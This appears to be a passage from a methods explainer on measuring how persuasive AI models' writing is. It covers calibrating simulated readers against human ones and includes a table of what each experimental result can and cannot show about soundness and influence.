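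Hullman and colleagues think simulated participants are useful for exploring ideas and designs, but that researchers need human data to confirm a result. Our evaluator could use simulated readers to find confusing sentences or choose topics. She could also use human readers to correct the simulated results. Suppose A's sensitivity is 5 points with simulated readers across 200 pairs of texts, and she tests a random 40 of those pairs on people. If the sensitivity for those 40 pairs is 5.3 points with simulated readers and 1.5 with people, the simulation is 3.8 points too high. Subtracting 3.8 from 5 gives a corrected estimate of 1.2 points for all 200 pairs. But if the simulated readers predict people's answers poorly, she will need almost as many people as she would without the simulation.

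### What each result would show

The conclusions below apply only to the audience, topics and kinds of flaw in the experiment. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between participants in the UK, the US and India, so a result from one country may not hold in another.

| Result | What the evaluator can conclude | What she can't conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Good support beats no message | The model persuades people | Its arguments are good |
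| A's total effect is larger than B's, and the interval for the difference excludes zero | A has more influence in this setting | A argues better, or would have more influence on people who hadn't agreed to read it |
| The claim alone does about as well as good support | The support adds little to the claim and its promise | People wanted the conclusion, since they may simply have trusted the source |
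| Good support beats flawed support, flawed support does at least as well as the claim alone, and the texts passed the checks | Persuasion depends partly on soundness | People would notice other kinds of flaw |
| Good support beats flawed support, but flawed support does worse than the claim alone | Part of the gap comes from flawed support putting people off | Good support adds the whole gap |
| Good support beats flawed support, but readers found it easier to follow or its promise more attractive | The two texts differ in persuasiveness | Soundness caused the difference |
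| The gap between good and flawed support has a wide interval that includes zero | The experiment was too small to tell | Soundness makes no difference |
| The whole interval for that gap lies within limits set in advance, and a pretested strong and weak pair shows that people were paying attention | These flaws made very little difference | People couldn't recognise the flaws if someone asked them to look |
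| B's gap is significant and A's isn't | B's persuasiveness depends partly on soundness | B is more sensitive than A |
| B's gap is larger than A's, and the interval for the difference excludes zero | B's persuasiveness depends more on soundness | A's readers were less careful, unless judges thought both models' flaws did equal damage |
| The pattern appears only with simulated readers | The pattern is worth testing on people | People would respond in the same way |
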